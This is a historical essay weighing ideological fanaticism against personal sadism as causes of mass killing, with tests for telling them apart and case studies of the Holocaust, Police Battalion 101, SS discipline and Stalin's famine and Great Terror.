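# Ideological fanaticism and personal sadism as causes of catastrophic rule

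## What the two explanations claim and how they can be tested

Mass killing is a large, coordinated campaign of lethal violence targeting civilians. Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria all carried it out, and scholars have long argued over what drove the people who ordered it. Two proposed explanations concern the rulers' minds. One is that they believed in a racial, revolutionary or religious doctrine so completely that they saw killing as a duty. The other is that they were cruel by temperament and had gained control of a state.

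The difference matters for preventing another catastrophe. Keeping cruel people out of office would not stop a mild-mannered ruler with a murderous ideology, while cruel people could adopt another ideology if that one were discredited. The two causes are hard to tell apart, mostly because the same person can be both fanatical and sadistic.

### The terms

Sadism is taking pleasure in the suffering of others, so that a person wants the suffering for its own sake. If a guard beats a prisoner to get a confession and stops once the prisoner signs, the beating was a means to the confession, however brutal it was. Continuing after that because he enjoys it would be sadism.

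Psychologists group sadism with three related traits and call the set the dark tetrad. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes the other three. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a constant need for admiration. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness, a lack of guilt, boldness and impulsiveness. The four traits tend to occur together. A manager would score high on all of them if he thought himself a genius, lied to get promoted, felt no guilt when colleagues lost their jobs over it and enjoyed watching them clear their desks.

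Malevolence is a high general level of these traits, and it is broader than sadism. A ruler who has his old comrades shot to secure his position, and feels nothing about it, is malevolent without being a sadist. Both come in degrees. Many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a small mishap, but, as Althaus and Baumann point out, very few enjoy watching torture.

An ideology is a political worldview that guides how a person or group interprets and judges events. A communist official who blames a failed harvest on sabotage by rich peasants is interpreting it through an ideology, and so is a liberal who blames it on price controls. Since nearly everyone with political opinions has an ideology in this sense, having one does little to explain catastrophic rule.

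Ideological fanaticism is narrower. Althaus and co-authors (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define it by three features:

- absolute certainty in a doctrine, usually because the believer has found an authority that cannot be wrong (Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right");
- division of humanity into a good camp and an irredeemably evil one;
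- readiness to use any means, including mass violence.

They find all three in *Mein Kampf*, which Hitler began publishing in 1925, eight years before he took office. The most dangerous form needs all three at a high level. A man who held Nazi racial theories only tentatively could still change his mind, and one who hated but was unwilling to use violence would not act on his hatred. Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

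The two explanations overlap at one point, retributivism, which is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. A retributivist fanatic wants his enemies to suffer, as a sadist does, but because he thinks they deserve it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier short post by Althaus, includes a line from Thomas Aquinas in which the blessed in heaven rejoice at the punishment of the wicked. It is difficult for an observer to tell whether such joy is a moral sentiment or sadism with a moral excuse, and the person who feels it may find it difficult too.

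Even so, the concepts are distinct enough that a ruler can fall under either, both or neither.

| | Sadistic | Not known to be sadistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fanatical** | Adolf Hitler, if the reports of his pleasure in executions are true | Maximilien Robespierre, who asked the French assembly to abolish the death penalty in 1791 and helped to lead the Terror two years later |
| **Not fanatical** | Caligula, as the Roman biographer Suetonius portrayed him | Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore |

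Each of these placements can be disputed. Suetonius was hostile to Caligula and wrote about eighty years after his death. Althaus and Baumann, who count Lee among the autocrats with relatively benevolent traits, warn that historians and journalists probably notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Rulers in the bottom right-hand cell can also do great harm. King Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents worked vast numbers of Congolese to death for rubber and ivory, seems to have been motivated by money.

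The cases in the top left-hand cell, where both causes are present, are the hardest to interpret. According to Althaus and co-authors, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always show highly elevated dark traits. If that is right, a list of the worst regimes cannot show whether fanaticism or dark traits caused the harm, because both are nearly always present, and the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

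### Where the contrast comes from

The best-known statement of the contrast is in *The Gulag Archipelago* (1973), by Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a Russian novelist who had been a prisoner in Stalin's camps. He wrote that Shakespeare's villains stopped at about a dozen corpses because they had no ideology. Macbeth's excuses were feeble, and his conscience tormented him. In Solzhenitsyn's view, a person must believe he is doing good before he can do evil on a great scale. A doctrine lets him believe this, as Christianity did for the inquisitors, race for the Nazis, and equality and the happiness of future generations for the Jacobins. He argued that a doctrine lets people kill more people and keep killing for longer, but he did not deny that people without one also kill.

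The passage comes from a chapter on the interrogators of the Soviet secret police. Solzhenitsyn thought these men knew perfectly well that the cases they built were invented, and he wrote that greed for power and gain kept them in their jobs. Ideology hardly figures in this portrait of the interrogators, although the portrait appears in the most famous text on ideology as the cause of mass murder.

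The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt had reached a related view in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that imposes an official ideology and tries to control nearly all of private life. Arendt argued that such regimes deduce their policies from a single premise, a supposed law of nature or history, and use terror to carry out that law. They condemn people for belonging to a category, whatever those people have done. She used the Nazi camps to contrast this terror with cruelty. In the early camps, the SA, the party's brown-shirted militia, tormented prisoners out of hatred and resentment. When the SS took over, she wrote, this spontaneous bestiality gave way to a cold and systematic destruction of human beings, which she found more horrifying. Her division into two phases is too neat, since SS guards also tortured prisoners for amusement,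 but it illustrates how a killing system could operate without depending on sadists.

In *Evil* (1997), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister traced violence to four roots: its use as a means to money or power, wounded self-regard, idealism, and sadism. He considered sadism the smallest of these and guessed from scattered testimony, not measurement, that about one perpetrator in twenty comes to enjoy inflicting harm. He also proposed that the enjoyment is often acquired. Most people feel revulsion the first time they hurt someone badly, but the revulsion fades with repetition, and for a few the relief that follows it grows into pleasure. If he is right, some of the sadism that witnesses report in a killing campaign developed during the campaign and cannot have started it.

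The contrast entered debates about artificial intelligence through two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. In April 2020 Althaus and Baumann argued that malevolent leaders had helped to cause several of the greatest catastrophes in history and could do worse with advanced technology. They conceded that a correlation between malevolent leaders and bad outcomes does not prove causation, and that extremist ideologies or political instability might matter more. In February 2026 Althaus and co-authors argued that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They presented it as an additional danger, related to malevolence. They stressed that many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, whereas malevolent people mostly look after themselves.

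In comments on the second essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, readers showed that the concept of fanaticism can be applied too broadly. One offered the Mongol conquests as an example of slaughter without a doctrine, and the reply cited scholars who think Genghis Khan believed heaven had ordained his rule. Another raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which the United States supported in the name of liberal democracy, and Althaus answered that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven them. Either reply may be correct, but if every counterexample turns out to contain some fanaticism, no atrocity could count against the theory. The malevolence explanation has the same problem, because a biographer who looks for cruelty in a mass murderer's youth will generally find some. Testing either explanation therefore requires deciding in advance what would count as evidence.

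### Three levels, and the rival explanations

The leader who decides, the officials who organise and the people who kill can have different motives, so an explanation can hold for one group and fail for another. A leader may order a massacre out of conviction, a transport official may schedule the trains because he wants promotion, and a policeman may shoot because his whole unit is shooting. Althaus and co-authors describe a similar mix in fanatical movements. They write that the leaders are often malignant narcissists, while many followers are ordinary people in search of meaning and certainty, and others are conformists or cynical opportunists.

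Confusing the levels leads to bad arguments in both directions. Baumeister's figure of one in twenty refers to perpetrators in general, so a sadist could still head every murderous regime, since dictators are few and aren't chosen at random. Likewise, proof that camp guards enjoyed their work would do little to explain why the camp existed.

Three rival explanations require neither fanaticism nor sadism: strategic incentives, obedience and career pressure. Strategic incentives are the gains a ruler can expect from killing, such as eliminating rivals, seizing land and frightening the population. The psychologist Stanley Milgram showed the force of obedience in 1963, when 26 of 40 American men gave a stranger what they believed was the maximum electric shock because an experimenter told them to continue. Career pressure arises when officials who meet a quota of arrests are promoted and those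 who miss it may be arrested themselves. Obedience and career pressure best explain the actions of organisers and killers, because a dictator has no superior to obey or impress. Strategic incentives also apply to dictators, and are the strongest rival explanation for their actions. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant, arguing that the elephant would trample just as many people without the rider.

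### Five tests

One test is to compare what the ruler said in private with what he said in public. A dictator who repeats the doctrine to his inner circle, in secret orders or in a diary, where he has no audience to win over, probably believes it, which counts against the idea that the doctrine was only propaganda. It does not prove that the belief caused the killing, and it does not rule out cruelty, since people with dark traits may be drawn to doctrines that excuse what they already want to do. If his private statements contradict his public ones, he seems to have used the doctrine as a tool. A lack of private statements shows little, because careful rulers leave few papers and their subordinates have learned to talk in slogans even at home.

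One test is whether the killing continues when it harms the ruler's interests. A ruler who kills for strategic reasons should stop shooting officers when he needs an army. If he continues, strategy becomes a much weaker explanation, but the result does not show whether doctrine or temperament is responsible. He may also have misjudged his interests or lost control of the officials below him. Self-destructive killing is not enough to establish ideology as the cause, because a paranoid ruler with no doctrine might also destroy his own side. This weakens the argument of one commenter who otherwise rejected ideological explanations but was willing to blame Stalin's Great Purge on ideology because it was useless and self-destructive. A ruler who stops when the killing starts to harm his interests shows prudence, which does not rule out ideological belief.

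The choice of victims is another test. Officials who select people by race, class or faith, including people who are harmless or useful to the regime, are following a doctrine. Temperament or calculation explains more when a ruler kills former friends, rivals and people who annoyed him. But fanatical doctrines tend to define their enemies loosely. Stalin executed Trotskyists, who were fellow Marxists, and the Islamic State killed other Muslims for insufficient piety. A killing motivated by a personal grudge can then easily look doctrinal, so the test works best where the category of victims was fixed before the killing began.

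Cruelty beyond what the stated goal needs is the most direct evidence of sadism, but it is easy to misread because cruelty that looks excessive may serve a purpose. Stalin's police tortured prisoners into confessing to imaginary treason, and the regime had a use for the confessions. Islamic State fighters burned captives alive on film and distributed the footage, which frightened enemies and may have attracted recruits. Private enjoyment is harder to explain by its usefulness. Althaus and Baumann cite the testimony of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that Hitler had a film of the hanging of the 1944 plotters "shown over and over again". If Speer told the truth, the repeat showings served no deterrent purpose. The motive could still be retribution rather than sadism, since a believer may hold that the guilty ought to suffer. Killing quickly and without display is evidence against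 sadism in whoever designed the method, though the guards may still have been cruel.

The last test, and the closest history comes to an experiment, is to see what happens when the leader changes but the doctrine stays the same. If the mass killing then ends, the official doctrine cannot have been sufficient to keep it going, and something about the leader mattered. That could have been his fears, his strategy or his own reading of the shared texts rather than cruelty, and his successors may have stopped only because they were afraid of being next. If the killing continues under a ruler with a different temperament, personality becomes a less likely explanation and doctrine, institutions and incentives become more likely ones, though the test does not show which of the three matters. The Soviet Union after 1953 and China after 1976 allow this comparison. Nazi Germany does not, because Nazi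 rule ended within days of Hitler's death.

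## Racial doctrine, Hitler and ordinary killers in Nazi Germany

When the Nazis took power in 1933 they wanted Jews to leave Germany, and more than half of the country's Jews had gone by the time war broke out. In the interview *Hitler and the Holocaust*, the British historian Ian Kershaw describes how the policy turned into extermination in steps. The invasion of Poland in September 1939 brought some two and a half million more Jews under German rule, and officials treated them with growing brutality. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, where SS and police units began shooting Jews by the thousand, and by August they were shooting women and children too. The leadership had planned to deport the rest of Europe's Jews into conquered Soviet territory, where hunger and forced labour would kill them. But the Soviet Union held out, and during the autumn and winter the regime turned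 to killing centres on Polish soil.

According to *One Day in Jozefow* by the American historian Christopher Browning (1991), 75 to 80 per cent of the people who would die in the Holocaust were still alive in mid-March 1942. Eleven months later, 75 to 80 per cent of all eventual victims were dead. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* puts the number of Jews killed at six million. About 2.7 million died at five killing centres and about two million in mass shootings and related massacres, while hunger, disease and violence in ghettos and camps killed most of the rest. The regime and its allies also killed around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, at least 250,000 Roma and at least 250,000 people with disabilities.

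### Planning and improvisation

Historians long disagreed about how much of this Hitler had planned. In *The War Against the Jews* (1975), Lucy Dawidowicz took what historians call the intentionalist position, arguing that he had meant to kill the Jews since the end of the First World War and had waited two decades for the chance. The German historian Hans Mommsen took the opposing, functionalist position. He described a "cumulative radicalisation" in which rival agencies competed by proposing ever harsher measures. Each measure created new problems, such as ghettos that nobody had arranged to feed, and officials responded with still harsher measures.

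If Hitler had settled on extermination by 1919, it is odd that his government spent the 1930s pushing its future victims abroad. The other account, that officials were only improvising, does not easily explain why they kept moving in the same direction.

*Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) links Hitler's aims to the initiative of people below him. The title comes from a routine 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the Ministry of Food. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted, so everyone had a duty to work towards him as he would wish, and that those who did it well would one day see their work become law. Kershaw thinks the regime operated in roughly this way. Hitler disliked paperwork, let the cabinet lapse and believed that many matters sorted themselves out if he left them alone. He set the broad aim of a racially pure Germany and backed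 people who acted on it. He authorised even the killing of over 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people with a few lines on his private notepaper, because he had ruled out a law.

Hitler asked his governors in the east only that they be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Arthur Greiser, who governed the Warthegau, a part of annexed Poland, took full advantage of this freedom and competed with a neighbouring governor to finish first. He recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that 100,000 Jews be killed, and in May 1942 he proposed also killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others worried about secrecy and wanted to consult Hitler about the Poles. Greiser replied that he saw no need, since Hitler had told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement.

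Many people who worked towards the Führer did not share his beliefs. Kershaw's examples include businessmen who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" descent, citizens who denounced their neighbours to settle scores, and industrialists who wanted slave labour. An ambitious official with no convictions could push policy in the same direction as a fanatic if he knew what Hitler wanted.

The organisers of the killing are hard to sort by motive. The Nuremberg Trials Project preserves the answers of one defendant who called the burning of synagogues in 1938 a scandal because nobody had ordered it. He refused to say the same of the order to exterminate the Jews, because it came from the head of state. But he also defended the killing of Jewish men as proper, which suggests that obedience was not his only motive.

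The organisers were also replaceable. In May 1942 Czechoslovak agents fatally wounded Reinhard Heydrich, who had coordinated the "Final Solution", and the killing sped up that summer without him. This is the closest Nazi Germany comes to a change-of-leader test, and it counts against the view that any one organiser's temperament was the cause. Ambition and obedience explain much of what these men did, but Hitler's doctrine determined which initiatives would please him.

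### Hitler's beliefs and the reports of his cruelty

In *Hitler and the Holocaust*, Kershaw agrees with the phrase "no Hitler, no Holocaust", though he calls Hitler a necessary but not sufficient cause. If he is right, Hitler's own motives matter more than those of anyone below him.

There is strong evidence that Hitler believed what he preached. In September 1919, before he led a party, he wrote to Adolf Gemlich that antisemitism should rest on reason, not emotion, and that its final aim must be the removal of the Jews. "Removal" did not yet clearly mean killing. *Mein Kampf* is an unreliable guide to how his views developed, and Richard Evans, in *The Age of Dictatorship*, advises scepticism about Hitler's claim there that he had formed most of his opinions before 1914. From 1919 onwards, however, the theme of removing the Jews is constant. In January 1939 Hitler "prophesied" in a speech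 that another world war would end in the destruction of Europe's Jews. Kershaw's later article *Hitler's Role in the "Final Solution"* points out that the prophecy was often repeated with the wrong date, 1 September 1939, the day the war began. The mistake is consistent with how closely Hitler connected the war with getting rid of the Jews.

Hitler spoke the same way in private. Over dinner with Himmler and Heydrich in October 1941, he blamed the Jews for Germany's two million dead in the First World War. That December the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, recorded in his diary that Hitler had told party leaders the world war had come and the annihilation of the Jews must follow. In the political testament he dictated on 29 April 1945, the day before his suicide, Hitler again blamed the Jews for the war and told his successors to uphold the racial laws. He was writing for posterity, so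 the testament is not quite a private document. But he had almost nothing left to gain from antisemitism, and could have dropped it if he had only used it as a tool.

The choice of victims also suggests that doctrine motivated the killing. The regime killed infants and old people who threatened nobody. In July 1944, with Allied armies already in France, German officials shipped about 1,700 Jews from the Greek islands of Rhodes and Kos towards Auschwitz.

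It is less clear that the killing damaged Hitler's war effort. Browning found that the assault on the Polish ghettos used almost no real military resources. The loss of labour was more serious. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish workers in camps around Lublin in two days. Himmler feared uprisings there after revolts in other camps. Hitler saw no conflict between the killing and the war. He believed Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 by stirring up unrest at home, so killing them seemed to him a way to avoid another defeat. He may have been reasoning strategically, but his premises came only from his doctrine.

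The evidence that Hitler took pleasure in cruelty is much thinner. The best-known evidence is Speer's statement about the film of the 1944 hangings. In his memoirs, however, Speer wrote that he had stayed away from the showing he knew about, and Hitler's air force adjutant, Nicolaus von Below, remembered Hitler as unwilling to look at such pictures. Historians have found no record that Hitler visited a killing centre. In his testament, Hitler claimed that the Jews had atoned for their guilt by "more humane means" than the hunger and bombing that Germans had suffered. This description of the gas chambers is grotesque, but he was using it to justify a punishment, and it does not suggest enjoyment.

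Diagnoses made at a distance do not establish whether a personality disorder explains Hitler's crimes. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a profile of Hitler for American intelligence. He correctly predicted that Hitler would most likely kill himself, but he had never examined him and relied partly on exiles and estranged associates, whose stories of sexual perversion historians cannot confirm. Later writers have used similar second-hand material to support different diagnoses, and biographers' ratings of Hitler's personality have the same weakness. The reasoning also tends to be circular, because the crimes are the main evidence for the disorder that is supposed to explain them.

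Hitler was certainly callous and vengeful, and he may have enjoyed some of the killing he ordered. But his fanaticism, unlike a private taste for cruelty, explains why Jews were the victims and why the killing extended to every Jew within reach.

### The policemen of Battalion 101

To find out why the shooters took part, Browning studied one unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101 from Hamburg, using interrogations of 210 former members conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s. The battalion had about 500 men, with an average age of 39, which the army considered too old for the front. Many had been dock workers, lorry drivers or salesmen, and about a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler came to power, in one of the least Nazi cities in Germany.

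On 13 July 1942 the battalion drove to the Polish village of Józefów. It had orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and to shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained this with tears in his eyes and reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed. The rest cleared the village and guarded the market place, and firing squads took the Jews into the forest and shot them in the neck at point-blank range. One policeman found that his second victim was a German, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter.

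More men dropped out after the shooting had begun. Some stayed near the lorries and looked busy, some fired past their victims, and others asked their officers to release them. In *Ordinary Men*, the closing chapter of a book first published in 1992, Browning (2024) estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of the battalion did not become killers. The others found later operations much easier. By the end of 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

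A Hamburg court convicted eleven of the men in 1968. JTA reported in *Eleven Nazi Policemen Are Found Guilty of Wartime Mass Murder of Jews* that six of them escaped punishment because they had been subordinates carrying out orders. Browning gives this excuse little weight, writing that in 45 years of trials no defendant had been able to document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The lieutenant who refused to take part at Józefów was later transferred home and promoted.

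Browning puts more weight on conformity. A man who refused left the killing to his comrades and seemed to be reproaching them, so most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill rather than too good. One man who had not taken up Trapp's offer said, "I was cowardly." Careers also mattered. Two men who refused explained that they had businesses at home and did not need promotion in the police.

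Browning treats ideology mostly as background. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Order Police Battalion 101* notes that police reservists received indoctrination as well as combat training. Browning read the surviving teaching materials and found that about two hundred issues of the weekly circulars contained only two articles entirely about Jews. Nothing in the materials prepared policemen to shoot unarmed women and children. He concludes that years of propaganda had left the men with contempt for Jews, and that the war then made it easy to count Jews among the enemy.

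He also compares the battalion with the Stanford prison experiment, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had young men play guards and about a third of the guards became cruel. This comparison is weaker now than in 1992, because in 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards.

Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that most Germans held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, a belief that Jews were evil and had to disappear from society, and that the policemen killed because they thought it was right. Very few of the men refused to kill, although they were free to. Goldhagen pointed to their gratuitous cruelty, the photographs they kept, and a captain who brought his pregnant wife to a ghetto clearance.

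Much of the disagreement between Goldhagen and Browning comes from how they treat the men's testimony. Goldhagen rejected statements in which the men excused themselves unless other evidence supported them, while Browning accepted some of these. The men had good reason to invent reluctance, and they also had reason to hide antisemitism, since under German law a racist motive could make a killing count as murder. But a historian who discards most reports of disgust will naturally conclude that the battalion killed willingly. Browning admits that the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and that he cannot tell what the men's silence about it means.

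Goldhagen can better explain whom the men were ready to kill. In September 1942 Trapp had orders to shoot 200 people at the village of Talcyn in reprisal for the death of a sergeant. His men shot 78 Poles, whom he had selected with the help of the mayor, and he then sent them to a nearby ghetto, where they shot about 180 Jews to fill the quota. Conformity does not explain why he spared Poles and not Jews. (Poland later tried Trapp and three others for killing the Poles. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, no other members of the battalion faced legal consequences for their actions in Poland in the immediate postwar years.)

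Browning can better explain the heavy drinking, the men who gave up, and the taboo on talking about Józefów afterwards. His account also fits the Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians whom the SS recruited from prisoner-of-war camps and used to clear ghettos alongside the battalion. A specifically German antisemitism could not have motivated them, although some may have been antisemitic themselves.

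Sadism is not the main cause in either account. Browning's clearest example of a sadist is Lieutenant Gnade, who at first rushed his men back from Minsk to avoid involvement in killing and only later learned to enjoy it. That fits Baumeister's suggestion that pleasure in killing is often acquired. Most of the other men seem to have killed at first out of conformity and later out of habit, and contempt for Jews made both easier.

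### How the SS judged its own killers

Himmler said he wanted killers who remained decent. On 4 October 1943, at Posen in occupied Poland, he told about ninety senior SS officers that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that apart from a few cases of human weakness they had endured it and stayed decent. He called the extermination of the Jews a duty to the German people and insisted that no SS man had the right to take even a cigarette from the victims' property.

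Another passage, in German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, shows what Himmler meant by decency. He said SS men owed honesty and loyalty only to people of their own blood. If ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. He added that Germans would never be "rough and heartless" when they did not have to be. Himmler limited his sympathy by race, whereas psychopaths, who could also have made the remark about the ditch, tend to be callous towards people in general. His listeners already knew about the killings, so he had little reason to mislead them, although he may have wanted to bind them to him as accomplices.

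Earlier that year the SS had tried one of its junior officers, Max Täubner, by this standard. He had led his men in massacring Jews in occupied Ukraine without orders. The Holocaust History Project's *The Supreme SS and Police Court summarily states the Nazi policy towards the Jews* reproduces parts of the verdict of 24 May 1943. The judges wrote that they would not punish Täubner for the killings as such, because "the Jews have to be exterminated". They excused him for thinking he had the authority to take part, and accepted that he had acted out of real hatred of Jews. They condemned him for his cruelty, which they considered unworthy of an SS officer, and for letting his men behave like a savage horde. He had also taken photographs and shown them to his wife and friends. They sentenced him to ten years in prison.

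The verdict matched a rule that Himmler had approved in October 1942. Men who shot Jews without orders for purely political reasons were normally to go unpunished, but those who did so from selfish, sadistic or sexual motives were to face trial. The SS leadership thus distinguished ideology from sadism in almost the same way that scholars do now.

One of Täubner's men, Walter Müller, had torn small children from their mothers, held them up with one hand and shot them with the other. The court dropped the case against him because he had acted under Täubner's orders. Discipline and secrecy seem to have mattered to the judges at least as much as the victims' suffering. Himmler pardoned Täubner in January 1945.

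Other sadists kept their posts. Josef Schwammberger commanded three forced-labour camps in Poland, and a Stuttgart court convicted him only in 1992. The judges found that he hated Jews and took satisfaction in torturing and killing them, JTA reported in *Schwamberger Gets Life Sentence for Killings Motivated by Hatred*. Prosecutors alleged that another SS officer, Wilhelm Rosenbaum, had ordered executions as his own "private affair", according to JTA's *Hamburg Court Sentences Former SS Officer to Life for Murdering Jews*.

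The SS knowingly used Oskar Dirlewanger, who had served a prison sentence for sexually abusing an underage girl. In 1940 his old comrade Gottlob Berger, who ran SS recruitment, helped him get command of a unit of convicted poachers, which later took in other criminals. Konrad Morgen, an SS judge, investigated him in Lublin for looting and extortion. After the war Morgen said that Dirlewanger had injected young Jewish women with strychnine and watched them die for amusement. Berger protected him, and the unit moved to Belarus, where it killed at least 30,000 civilians, according to Timothy Snyder's *Bloodlands* (2010). In August 1944 it massacred civilians in Warsaw, and the following month Dirlewanger received the Knight's Cross, one of Germany's highest decorations.

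Täubner went to prison for cruelty, while Dirlewanger, who was probably crueller, won a medal. Dirlewanger had a powerful friend, and his methods suited the leadership's campaign to terrorise the population. His sadism made many deaths worse and may have increased the number of people killed. But he did not decide to invade Belarus or to treat its villagers as expendable, and other German units there, whose commanders had no reputation for sadism, also burned people alive in their villages.

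## Personality and Marxist-Leninist doctrine in Stalin's terror

Joseph Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in March 1953. Its official doctrine, Marxism-Leninism, taught that history is a struggle between classes, and that a communist party leads the workers towards a classless society while the old propertied classes and the capitalist states abroad try to stop it. The regime outlived Stalin by almost forty years and kept the doctrine, so historians can compare the same party with and without him.

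### The famine of 1932–33

Hunger caused the largest loss of life under Stalin. Between 1929 and 1933 the government forced most peasants onto collective farms and deported about two million people as kulaks, its word for rich peasants. It took grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, and kept taking it after harvests failed. Estimates of famine deaths range from about 5.5 million to more than 8 million, with 3.5 to 5 million in Ukraine and around 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017) describes the famines as engineered by industrialisation, but historians dispute whether Stalin wanted people to starve. Robert Conquest, in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), argued that he used hunger to break Ukraine as a nation. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), found no plan to kill,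 and pointed out that the leaders cut Ukraine's grain quota several times and sent some relief. But in January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, and he must have known that this would kill many of them. That May he wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the grain growers were waging a "silent war" against Soviet power. If he meant it, his doctrine had taught him to see starving people as saboteurs, whether or not he had planned the famine.

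### How the Great Terror worked

The Great Terror began as a purge of party officials, and in July 1937 Stalin extended it to the general population. In "The Great Terror," a chapter of *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), Jansen and Petrov describe how he had the Politburo, the party's top committee, instruct regional leaders to register the kulaks and criminals who had come home from exile. The regions had five days to report how many they would shoot and how many they would imprison.

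At the end of the month Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), issued Order No. 00447. In it he claimed that former kulaks, church activists, members of banned parties and escaped prisoners were "lying low" in the villages and had caused most of the sabotage on farms and railways and in factories (Ezhov 1937, translated in *Mass Repressions*). The NKVD was to deal with them "once and for all" by shooting the most hostile and sending the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each region received a quota for each group, and the quotas totalled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms.

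Local NKVD offices took names from their card files. An "operational group" then arrested the suspects, interrogated them, and sent short case files to a troika, a panel of three, usually the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. The troika never saw the accused. The Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death on 9 October 1937, according to Gregory's chapter *The Great Terror* in *Lenin's Brain*. The operational group also shot the condemned. The head of the human rights organisation Memorial said in Caucasian Knot's report on *Stalin's execution lists* (2013) that most victims learned of their sentence only at the moment of execution.

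Regions could apply for higher quotas, and Khlevniuk (2015) writes in *Stalin* that everyone understood this right to be a duty. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions. By 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the local NKVD chief asked Moscow to approve the 50 death sentences that exceeded his latest limit. The operation was planned to last four months but continued until November 1938. The troikas sentenced 767,397 people under Order 00447, 386,798 of them to death.

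At the same time, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and other minorities with ties to foreign states. These had no quotas; regional officers compiled lists of suspects in albums and sent them to Moscow, where department heads went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. Jansen and Petrov count 247,157 death sentences, over 111,000 of them in the Polish operation. Contact with foreigners was enough for an arrest, and only about a third of the people condemned in the German operation were German.

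Stalin handled the purge of the elite himself. The NKVD sent him 383 lists of officials, officers and writers with the sentences already filled in, and he and a few colleagues approved 38,679 executions. According to Bessmertny Barak, Stalin signed first, and on one list he wrote "For the execution of all 138 individuals". *Stalin's secret kill lists* (Neumeyer, 2013) describes a 1934 newspaper photograph of Ivan Nosov gazing at his friend Stalin during a speech. Three years later, Stalin wrote "za" ("in favour") on a list that condemned Nosov.

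Interrogators tortured prisoners to get confessions. A confession could replace all other evidence, and each one supplied names for further arrests. In early 1939 Stalin told regional officials that the party's Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937, and he called it a correct method.

An incomplete Soviet Interior Ministry count from 1953 gives 681,692 death sentences for 1937 and 1938. Jansen and Petrov put the number shot at about 700,000. The French historian Nicolas Werth, whose work is adapted in The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, puts it at 800,000. Fewer than one in ten of those arrested were party members at the time.

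### Stalin's temperament

Any explanation of the terror that starts from Stalin's personality depends on his having controlled it. Khlevniuk reports that Ezhov visited Stalin's office almost 290 times in 1937 and 1938, for a total of 850 hours. On a typical day he sent Stalin 25 documents. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) finds that regional officials also affected the choice of target groups and the size of the quotas. But they competed within a system that Stalin had set up, and they stopped when he told them to.

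Stalin wrote "beat, beat!" beside one man's name, and he asked Ezhov whether another prisoner, who would not confess, was in a prison or a hotel. Georgi Dimitrov, the leader of the Communist International, recorded a toast that November in which Stalin promised to destroy every enemy of the state's unity along with "his kin, his family". Stalin's trade commissar, Arkady Rozengolts, described him as "suspicious to the point of insanity" and given to fits of rage. Rozengolts said this as a prisoner of the NKVD, which makes it less reliable, although an interrogator had no obvious reason to invent it.

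Robert Tucker argued in *Stalin in Power* (1990) that Stalin had an idealised picture of himself as the hero of the revolution, second only to Lenin. The Old Bolsheviks, who had made the revolution alongside him, remembered a less impressive figure. In Tucker's account, Stalin could not bear their doubts and came to regard anyone who had them as an enemy of the revolution. This psychological theory explains the show trials, where his old rivals had to publicly declare themselves traitors, better than it explains why he killed hundreds of thousands of peasants who had never met him.

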